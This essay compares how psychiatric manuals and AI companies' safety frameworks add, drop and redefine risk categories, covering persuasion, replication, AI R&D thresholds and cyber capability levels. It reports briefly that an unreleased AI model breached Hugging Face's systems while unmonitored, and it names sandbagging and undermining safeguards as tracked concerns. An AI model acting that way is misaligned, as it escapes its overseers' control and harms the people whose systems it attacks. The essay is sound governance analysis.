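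The protests made the association look at Hooker's evidence, which was already sixteen years old when the trustees voted, so psychiatrists did not simply give in to pressure. Stigma was also a legitimate consideration, since employers and officials used the diagnosis to justify discrimination. The episode also improved the test for adding other conditions. Spitzer built distress and impairment into DSM-III's general definition of a mental disorder, and anyone proposing a new diagnosis still has to satisfy a version of it.

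The category took years to disappear completely. The trustees replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being gay, and a renamed version of that diagnosis lasted until 1987. WHO classified homosexuality itself as a disorder until the tenth edition of the ICD, which its member states approved in 1990, more than sixteen years after the trustees' decision.

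### Gaming disorder

The two lists also differed on whether to add gaming disorder. The American Psychiatric Association put internet gaming disorder on its list of conditions for further study in 2013. WHO included gaming disorder as a full diagnosis in ICD-11, released in 2018. WHO's definition covers people who have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair their lives, normally for at least a year.

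Dozens of researchers signed papers opposing the gaming disorder category, one by Espen Aarseth and colleagues in 2017 and another by Antonius van Rooij and colleagues in 2018. They argued that researchers had borrowed too many of the criteria for problem gaming from drug addiction and gambling. They also argued that heavy gaming might be a symptom of another condition, such as depression, rather than a disorder of its own, and that a formal diagnosis could stigmatize millions of healthy players. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that clinics were already seeing patients who needed help, and that a shared definition would make it easier to study and treat them.

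In 2017, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues tested the DSM's draft criteria for internet gaming disorder on nearly 19,000 people in four countries. Only 0.3 to 1 percent of the general population might have qualified for a diagnosis. This result can be used to argue for the category, because a strict definition evidently excludes most players, or against it, because such a rare condition is hard to study well.

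Games industry trade associations in several countries urged WHO to reconsider the gaming disorder category, while some of its academic critics reported that a WHO official had told them of heavy pressure from Asian countries to include it. In May 2019 WHO's member states adopted ICD-11 as a whole, without a separate vote on gaming disorder.

A holding list would have suited the evidence, but ICD-11 doesn't have one. WHO also had a better reason than the psychiatrists to add the condition early, because countries need a code before they can count cases, and those counts may help show whether the category is sound.

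### Payments to the DSM's advisers

Drug companies have a more direct interest in psychiatric diagnoses than games companies do, because a new or wider diagnosis can mean more patients for a drug. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (BMJ, January 2024), Davis and colleagues identified 168 members of the panels and task force for the 2022 text revision. Of these, 92 were doctors based in the United States, so any payments to them from drug and device makers should appear in Open Payments, a federal database. Fifty-five of the 92, or 60 percent, had received money between 2016 and 2019. The payments totaled $14.2 million, most of it research funding.

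The problem goes back at least to DSM-IV. Lisa Cosgrove, who also worked on the 2024 study, and colleagues reported in 2006 that 56 percent of that manual's 170 panel members had financial ties to drug companies, including every member of the mood disorders and schizophrenia panels.

Neither study shows that anyone changed a criterion for money. Leading researchers often run drug trials, so a panel of experts tends to include people funded by drug companies, and the investigators had no record of how the members argued or voted. But clinicians reading the 2022 manual could not judge for themselves whether funding had influenced the criteria, because the association did not publish contributors' financial interests in it, although it had done so for DSM-5. Outsiders could count the payments only because US law required companies to report them.

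### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies have no equivalent of the DSM's long research requirements, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for adding a risk to its Tracked Categories.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the AI ability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
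| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could have done it on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right |

OpenAI tests its new frontier models in every Tracked Category. In April 2025 the Tracked Categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, the three areas with a "High" threshold.

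The Research Categories rank below these and cover abilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI named five: acting independently over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), replicating and surviving without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons. It promised to work on tests for them, review them periodically and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

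Nuclear weapons had been part of a tracked category until then. OpenAI moved them to the lower list largely because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings, and because materials such as enriched uranium are hard to get. Their place on that list doesn't mean that OpenAI considers the harm small, since a deadly risk can still fail the criterion on measurement.

The Research Categories resemble the DSM's holding list but lack its draft criteria. Psychiatrists publish provisional definitions that list symptoms, whereas OpenAI set no capability thresholds for its Research Categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company should at least define the levels, even if it could not yet measure them. A research category can still have practical effects, though conditions on the DSM's list are not meant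 to. If a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, for example, OpenAI plans to address long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own.

OpenAI also used to have something like WHO's blank codes. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks not yet on the list. Mowshowitz complained that the 2025 version had dropped this promise, so that OpenAI would now revise the framework only after a new risk became known. The comparison with WHO partly supports the complaint, since blank codes are a way to prepare for new diseases, though they can't help anyone find them.

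### How persuasion lost its place

Persuasion was one of the four tracked categories in the 2023 framework. OpenAI defined its levels by comparing a model with human persuaders:

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
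| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest |

OpenAI thought that a model at the top level for persuasion would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Under the rules at the time, it could release a model only if the model rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It had rated two recent models, o1 and GPT-4.5, Medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release.

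OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, just before releasing its next major model, o3. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), three other measures would cover the risk: its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for excluding persuasion. It believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labeling where content came from. It also judged that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion. It didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, although its wording suggests severity.

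That is a thin explanation for dropping one of four categories. Sixteen months earlier, the company had described persuasion at its worst as a threat to whole countries, and it did not say why it changed its mind. It also did not explain why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories, a list that exists for risks that fail the criteria.

Mowshowitz was content with the nuclear change but strongly opposed this one. He suspected that the fifth criterion had led to it, and thought the criterion fit poorly here. OpenAI excludes harms that people can remedy because society can deal with those as they appear. That is sensible, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might convince people that there was nothing to remedy.

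Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the change ignored especially exposed people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments.

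The best defense came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. The researcher pointed out that persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, had found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Terms of service might therefore be a reasonable way to handle harmful uses. This is a good argument for managing persuasion differently, but it is no reason for OpenAI to stop measuring it.

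### Other companies' additions and demotions

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, announcing a new capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

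Two leading companies looked at much the same risk within six months and reached opposite decisions. They may have disagreed more about what a list is for than about the facts. OpenAI wanted a short list of risks with mature tests, while Google DeepMind was willing to set a threshold and then, as Flynn and colleagues put it, keep investing in ways to measure the risk.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some of its risk areas, to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. A year earlier, OpenAI had deleted its Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions, though they had let outsiders see a model moving up the scale before it reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment,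 with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic had demoted a category before either of them. The first version of its policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached the threshold automatically needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up work on the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for the stronger safeguards.

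The DSM has a similar halfway status, a chapter for conditions that may need attention but are not disorders. The American Psychiatric Association added suicidal behavior and self-injury to that chapter in 2022. Gen Re thought the change useful because both matter in planning a patient's care, whether or not the patient has a disorder. A checkpoint likewise makes people act on a warning sign without settling how dangerous it is.

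Anthropic explained its change to the replication category better than OpenAI explained its change to persuasion, because Anthropic stated what the category was for, why it changed its mind and what would still happen when a model reached that capability. Anthropic's decision is more debatable. When OpenAI moved replication to its own lower list in 2025, Mowshowitz objected that a new set of tests, RepliBench, had just shown models getting close to being able to replicate. Anthropic's checkpoint also did not last, as none of the four thresholds in its current policy is specifically about replication.

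### Persuasion after the 2026 experiments

Researchers have since learned much more about how persuasive AI is. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

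*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, followed in November. In its experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

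These results weaken the claim that persuasion is too vague to measure. Both teams measured it on real people, and one compared AI directly with skilled humans, the kind of comparison OpenAI's 2023 levels called for. But such experiments are slow, and an eight-week trial would not meet OpenAI's desire for automated tests that keep up with frequent releases.

Persuasion is also arguably net new. A campaign could hire canvassers in 2021, but it could not hire a better-than-professional one for every voter at almost no cost. The severity criterion is much harder to meet, because a large change of opinion about one economic policy or a successful charity appeal is far less severe than thousands of deaths. The covert experiment is mildly reassuring about whether the harm is irremediable, because the manipulation that people would find hardest to notice and resist had very little effect. The open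 conversation had a large effect, but a real campaign would first have to persuade people to take part in one.

On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right that persuasion does not meet all five of its criteria. But leaving persuasion off the Research Categories now looks like a mistake, because AI beats experts at it and nobody has yet measured its worst effects, and the list is meant for such abilities.

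The 2023 rules would also have required OpenAI to decide whether an AI that beats debate champions was a "country-wide change agent" before releasing it. Such an AI is surely above Medium, which OpenAI set at typical human writing and ordinary conversation. But OpenAI never said how to measure a country-wide change agent, so the answer is unclear.

### Companies that write the categories that bind them

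When a company drops a risk category, an obvious suspicion is that the category had become inconvenient. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies played down particular risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The persuasion category fits this description because, when it was dropped, two models were one level below the limit and a stronger one was about to come out, although that doesn't prove the motive.

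OpenAI's cybersecurity category is a counterexample, at least so far. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, disclosed early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold and stopped much of its work with Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. The breach was part of the reason, but a category that OpenAI had written for itself clearly helped to slow it down.

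OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Rewriting a rule when it first applies can be reasonable, because that is when people discover its flaws, but it is also when the company has most to gain from weakening it.

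Whenever a company changes its list of risk categories, it would be useful for it to publish how its latest models scored in the old category and what keeping that category would have required of it. Financial disclosure of the kind missing from the 2022 DSM would add less, since readers already know that OpenAI pays its own staff. WHO already asks people who propose changes to its disease classification to estimate the effect on the statistics. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, it could have published o3's rating on the old scale, and readers would have known whether the change let the company release a model it would otherwise have had to hold back.

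Companies have begun to address conflicts of interest among outside reviewers. Anthropic's current policy rules out external reviewing organizations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with a financial interest in it or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside groups and includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. But none of these outside reviewers decides which risks belong on the list.

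Giving outsiders a vote on the list would address the objection more directly, if the right people voted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. A vote among those twelve would resemble the psychiatrists' ballot of 1974, in which a profession decided on its own categories, and every voter would have some interest in a shorter list. WHO's practice of giving the vote to the people who need the figures is a better model. For AI, the voters might be governments, independent researchers and the organizations that have to deal with the harm.

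Lawmakers have already put one category back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets such requirements. Persuasion thus returned to one of OpenAI's lists thirteen months after the company had removed it from the other. However, the framework sets out three levels of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Outside pressure can evidently get a company to list a risk more easily than it can get the company to define that risk well.

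A holding list would be easier for companies to adopt than a vote. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its Research Categories in 2025, kept the old definitions as a draft and published new test results as they came in. It could still have released its models, and the experiments of 2026 would have given it a reason to review the category. Such a list needs deadlines, though, or companies can leave awkward risks on it indefinitely. Binge eating disorder stayed on one for 19 years, and OpenAI has promised only to review its Research Categories "periodically".

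## Changing a definition while keeping its name

A changed definition is harder to spot than an added or dropped category because the table of categories looks the same as before. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, a row disappeared from the table and critics complained at once. When only the definition changes, the line on the graph continues without a gap, and a search for the label returns results from both the old and new definitions. Hospital databases and spreadsheets of test scores can make this worse by storing the label without the edition that defined it.

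Psychiatrists have often changed a disorder's definition while keeping its name. They define most disorders by counting symptoms, so a committee can change who qualifies for a diagnosis by changing the number of symptoms required.

### Autism before and after 2013

DSM-IV had a group called "pervasive developmental disorders". Most people in it had one of three diagnoses: autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, or a residual category called pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS). In 2013 DSM-5 merged these into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. The criteria changed a good deal, but the name in the statistics barely changed, because researchers and health agencies had been calling the whole group "autism spectrum disorders" for years.

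| | DSM-IV autistic disorder | DSM-5 autism spectrum disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Social interaction; communication; restricted and repetitive behavior | Social communication and interaction; restricted and repetitive behavior |
| Symptoms on the list | 12, four in each area | 7, three social and four behavioral |
| Minimum | 6, including two social, one in communication and one behavioral | All three social and two of the four behavioral |
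| Unusual reactions to sound, touch and so on | Not on the list | One of the four behavioral symptoms |
| Onset | Before age three | Early in development, though it may become obvious only later |

DSM-IV required only two social symptoms and one repetitive behavior for a diagnosis of Asperger's disorder, provided the person had no significant language delay. It set no minimum number of symptoms for PDD-NOS.

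DSM-5 allows 11 combinations of symptoms, compared with 2,027 for DSM-IV's autistic disorder. A person must have all three social symptoms and at least two of the four behavioral ones, so only the behavioral symptoms can vary. There are six ways to have exactly two of those, four ways to have three and one way to have all four. A child with two of the social symptoms and all four behavioral ones has six of the seven symptoms and still doesn't qualify under DSM-5.

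In other respects the new criteria are looser. Clinicians can count symptoms a person no longer has, sensory reactions now help someone qualify, and the age limit is gone. Nobody could have predicted from the text alone whether the number of autistic people would rise or fall.

The committee had evidence that the old subtypes were unreliable. In 2012 Catherine Lord and colleagues published a study of 2,102 children and teenagers at 12 university clinics. Their scores on standard measures were similar from clinic to clinic, but the share diagnosed with each subtype, such as Asperger's disorder or PDD-NOS, differed widely.

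### Why the autism estimates disagree

The association published draft criteria well before the manual, and researchers began applying both definitions to the same people. James McPartland and colleagues (2012) used data from the DSM-IV field trial, Marisela Huerta and colleagues (2012) used three research datasets, and Matthew Maenner and colleagues (2014) used the health and school records that the CDC collects to estimate how common autism is.

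| Study | People with a DSM-IV diagnosis | Share who also met DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| McPartland and colleagues | 657 | 61 percent |
| Maenner and colleagues | 6,577 | 81 percent |
| Huerta and colleagues | 4,453 | 91 percent |

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. The clinicians in the DSM-IV field trial filled in checklists designed around older criteria. If a checklist has no good question about sensory reactions, a child who has them will appear not to. Huerta's team had long parent interviews and direct observations, with several questions about each criterion, so a child had many chances to meet it.

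Among children with other conditions, however, Huerta's team found that the DSM-5 criteria correctly excluded only 53 percent when the researchers relied on parents' reports. McPartland's team put the figure at 95 percent. A method that finds a symptom easily will keep more of the old cases, but it will also include more people who never had the disorder.

The share of people who keep a diagnosis also depends on the mix of patients. In McPartland's sample, 76 percent of people with autistic disorder met the new criteria, against 25 percent of those with Asperger's disorder and 28 percent of those with PDD-NOS. In a South Korean study by Young Shin Kim and colleagues (2014), the shares for the same groups were 99, 92 and 63 percent. In both studies, people with autistic disorder were the most likely to keep the diagnosis, so a larger share of a sample will lose it if the sample includes many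 milder cases.

Kristine Kulage and colleagues pooled 33 such studies in 2020 and estimated that DSM-5 would reduce autism diagnoses by about 21 percent. Official American figures show no drop of that size. The CDC applied both definitions to its 2014 data and found that about 1 in 59 eight-year-olds had autism under the old definition and slightly fewer under the new one. By 2022 its estimate had reached 1 in 31.

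One reason the expected fall did not appear is a note in DSM-5 under which anyone with a well-established old diagnosis should be given the new one. The CDC applied the same principle in its count. Awareness of autism was also growing, and the CDC later changed its counting method. The total can therefore rise even when the definition becomes stricter, and a reader who has only the published totals cannot separate the effect of the definition from the effects of the other changes.

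### Post-traumatic stress disorder

When DSM-5 replaced DSM-IV, the number of people who met the definition of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) hardly changed, but they were not all the same people. DSM-IV listed 17 symptoms in three groups and required that the person had reacted to the traumatic event with fear, helplessness or horror. DSM-5 dropped that requirement and listed 20 symptoms in four groups. It also required active avoidance of reminders for a diagnosis and no longer counted the sudden natural death of a relative as a qualifying event.

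Charles Hoge and colleagues (2014) gave 1,822 American infantry soldiers questionnaires based on DSM-IV and DSM-5. The share who screened positive was similar, at about 13 percent under DSM-IV and 12 percent under DSM-5, but many of the individuals were different. Of the 221 soldiers who met the old criteria, 67 did not meet the new ones, and 59 others met only the new ones. The change would matter to a soldier whose treatment or pension depended on the diagnosis, even though an army planning its clinics could ignore it.

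DSM-5 expanded the definition of PTSD, but WHO narrowed it in ICD-11 to three core elements: re-experiencing the event as if it were happening now, avoiding reminders of it, and feeling constantly under threat. Researchers usually test for six symptoms, two per element, and require at least one of each pair, which gives 27 qualifying combinations. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant (2013) calculated that DSM-5 allows 636,120 combinations.

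Blair Wisco and colleagues (2016) compared the DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions of PTSD in a national sample of American adults and two groups of veterans in treatment. Rates were 10 to 30 percent lower under the ICD-11 definition, which was then a proposal. ICD-11 has a separate diagnosis, complex PTSD, for people who also have lasting trouble with their emotions, self-image and relationships. A person receives one diagnosis or the other, so a table with a single row for "PTSD" may leave out some of the most severely affected patients.

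### How much of the change is noise

Two clinicians can disagree about a patient even when they use the same edition. Anyone who wants to blame a change in the figures on a new definition first needs to know how much disagreement there was already. Psychiatrists usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 20. They agree that 10 patients have it and that 70 do not, so p_o is 0.80. If they had each assigned their 20 diagnoses at random, they would have agreed on 68 patients on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 80 percent because chance alone would produce most of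 that agreement.

The American Psychiatric Association ran field trials of DSM-5 at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada, with more than 2,000 patients. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results in 2013.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
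| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed, then left out) | 0.00 |

Regier's team rated 14 of the 23 diagnoses with usable results good or very good, meaning they scored 0.4 or higher. The team rated six others questionable and three unacceptable.

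The figure for depression drew the most attention because depression is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. The DSM-IV field trials had reported 0.59. The criteria for depression barely changed between the two editions, so the drop probably came from how the researchers ran the trials. For DSM-5 they used ordinary clinicians and typical patients, without the structured interviews and careful selection that had raised earlier figures.

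Kappa can also be used to estimate how many cases a second clinician would not confirm. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in a share p of their patients, the second will confirm a fraction p + κ(1 − p) of the first one's cases. In a clinic where a quarter of the children receive an autism diagnosis and kappa is 0.69, the second clinician confirms 0.25 + 0.69 × 0.75, or 77 percent. Almost a quarter of the diagnosed children lose the diagnosis even though the criteria are the same. For depression at the same frequency, more than half the diagnosed patients would lose it.

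So if one clinician uses the old edition and another uses the new one, a study could report a retention rate of 77 percent solely because of ordinary disagreement between clinicians. Maenner's team avoided most of this problem by applying both rules to the same recorded symptoms. McPartland's team compared recorded symptoms with an earlier clinician's judgment, so some of the loss they found may be noise.

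In a large population, this noise mostly affects individuals. The second clinician also diagnoses some children whom the first one cleared, which keeps the totals about the same. AI companies classify only a few models at a time, so they can't rely on such differences to cancel out.

### Five models and two cut-offs

A regulator might score five AI models from 0 to 100 on a test of hacking ability and call those that score at least 60 "high-risk." It might then raise the cut-off to 75.

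| Model | Score | High-risk at 60 | High-risk at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | No | No |
| B | 55 | No | No |
| C | 63 | Yes | No |
| D | 71 | Yes | No |
| E | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

The number of high-risk models falls by two thirds, though no model's hacking ability has changed. If the regulator had lowered the cut-off to 50, the number would have risen to four.

The effect is worse when the models change too. Suppose the five companies release successors a year later, and each scores 10 points higher than its predecessor. Four of the new models would be high-risk under the old cut-off and two under the new one. If the regulator reports three high-risk models in the first year and two in the second, the public sees an improvement, even though the number would have risen by one if the regulator had used either cut-off for both years.

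If repeating the test can easily change a score by five points, noise could also put Model C on either side of 60. With only five models, that alone would change the total by a third.

Few real AI thresholds are numbers on a test. Most are sentences, so a company moves the cut-off by rewriting a phrase.

### Five wordings of one Anthropic threshold

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that does AI research. Its name has stayed roughly the same, changing from "Autonomous AI Research and Development" to "Automated R&D in key domains".

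| Date | What a model must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI scaling |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| February 2026 | Be able to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year |
| April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress compared with a world where AI did not contribute much to research |
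| July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace ever seen without much help from AI |

The versions differ most clearly on a model that can do everything a junior researcher does from home but hasn't noticeably sped up the field. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic would have had to say that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 text, the model would have crossed the lower of two thresholds. Since February 2026, it crosses no threshold under this heading. A company could now replace all its junior researchers with a model that remains below the threshold, provided that it still needed its senior ones.

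The upper level from 2025 was tied to a figure, two years' growth in effective computing power within one year. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, combining 4.2 times more hardware use, 2.8 times better algorithms and 3 times better use of finished models. Two such years in one would mean a 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, increase. The test covered growth in the world's most capable model, whoever built it and whatever the cause. Read literally, it would have counted a boom that came purely from buying more chips, although the heading referred to a model's ability to cause the acceleration.

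The February text shifted attention to the model and set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling what each researcher gets done. Doubling each researcher's output is easier, since a laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers.

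In April, Anthropic settled on the first meaning and explained that, because progress multiplies, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly gain. If a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold one. The new text counted a speed-up only if automation was plausibly a substantial cause, which excluded one caused by hiring or extra chips. It also added that the threshold would be crossed, even without a speed-up, on the day the company established that a set of models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

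The July change is the subtlest. Suppose the best sustained pace without AI help was a 9-fold gain per year. Chips then become scarce, and human researchers alone would manage only a 3-fold gain, but AI tools bring the total back to 9-fold. AI has doubled the pace, because a 9-fold gain equals two years of 3-fold gains. Under the April wording, Anthropic could have declared the threshold crossed. The July wording also requires an 81-fold gain, equal to two years at the earlier best pace, so the same situation falls far short.

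Anthropic explained that it had this kind of case in mind. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and if AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace may well stay flat. In the same edit, Anthropic replaced a requirement that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration with one that this "seems likely", which also makes the threshold harder to reach.

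Names can also be a poor guide to what changed in other entries on Anthropic's list. Between April and July, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" was renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but its definition stayed the same. Anthropic kept the name "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" but changed its definition. The weapons previously had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but since May the damage need only be comparable. A model previously had to give significant help to a well-supported team, and must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The first criterion became easier to meet and the second harder, much as happened with autism.

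### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's early policies used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. In 2023 the term covered both models and the safeguards around them. From October 2024 it covered only the safeguards, so "ASL-3" could describe a model before that date but not afterward.

A level's requirements could also change. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The old text had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. The company put its first models under ASL-3 that month.

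Anthropic had planned to write detailed rules for ASL-4 and above as its models approached those levels. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In February 2026 it gave up fixed levels for future models, although it still uses the term ASL for its current safeguards. Its policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that even a well-funded group could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

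Anthropic said that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models exist. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

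That decision was creditable, but the alternative has a drawback. Under the 2025 text, a model that dramatically sped up AI research needed security at ASL-4 or better, which meant protection against theft by foreign states. The current policy includes security of roughly that strength in a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI points out that, at this threshold, the company instead commits to pursuing goals from its own published roadmap.

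The change is also the opposite of the one psychiatrists made in DSM-III, when they adopted explicit criteria because clinicians who relied on judgment kept disagreeing. Anthropic has moved from lists of requirements to judgments about arguments, and it acknowledges that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It could measure this disagreement as the psychiatrists did, by giving two teams the same evidence, having each decide separately whether a model has crossed a threshold, and publishing how often they agree.

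### OpenAI's levels and the first Critical model

When OpenAI deleted its Low and Medium levels in 2025, a rating of "below High" became much less informative. The equivalent in the five-model example would be publishing the "yes" and "no" columns without the scores, which would make Models A and B look the same.

By contrast, OpenAI kept both the name and the definition of the Critical level for cybersecurity when it first used them. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

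On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, repeats the two conditions almost word for word and concludes that Astra meets the threshold.

The evidence in the post is impressive but narrower than the definition. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. A strict reader could object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems,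 and that the post does not cover every level of severity.

OpenAI evidently chose to apply the threshold cautiously, and it had a recent reason to. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

OpenAI applied the Critical label less strictly than its 2025 framework might have led people to expect. It had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But its pause covered only part of the work, and it restarted its largest run on August 28, four days before declaring the model Critical. It released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

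This may have complied with the rule. The framework let development continue once suitable safeguards existed, and OpenAI described the ones it had added. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, and further layers of monitoring were meant to catch the rest. But Astra was the first model at this level, and OpenAI decided what protection a Critical model needed while it was preparing to sell this one. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in development, for the structured safety arguments the company wants before major training runs. The definition of Critical was the same in 2025, when the label was said to mean a halt, and in 2026, when a Critical model was on sale.

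### Learning or loosening

A company may change a threshold because it has learned that the old wording covered the wrong models, because it found that wording inconvenient, or both. Either explanation fits most of these edits.

The direction of a change doesn't show whether it was justified. Most of Anthropic's 2026 edits to the research threshold made it harder to reach while its models were getting closer to it. That looks bad, but the DSM-5 committee also made autism harder to diagnose in most respects, and it had good evidence for merging the subtypes. Companies also didn't always move in their own favor. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical when it could have argued about the word "many".

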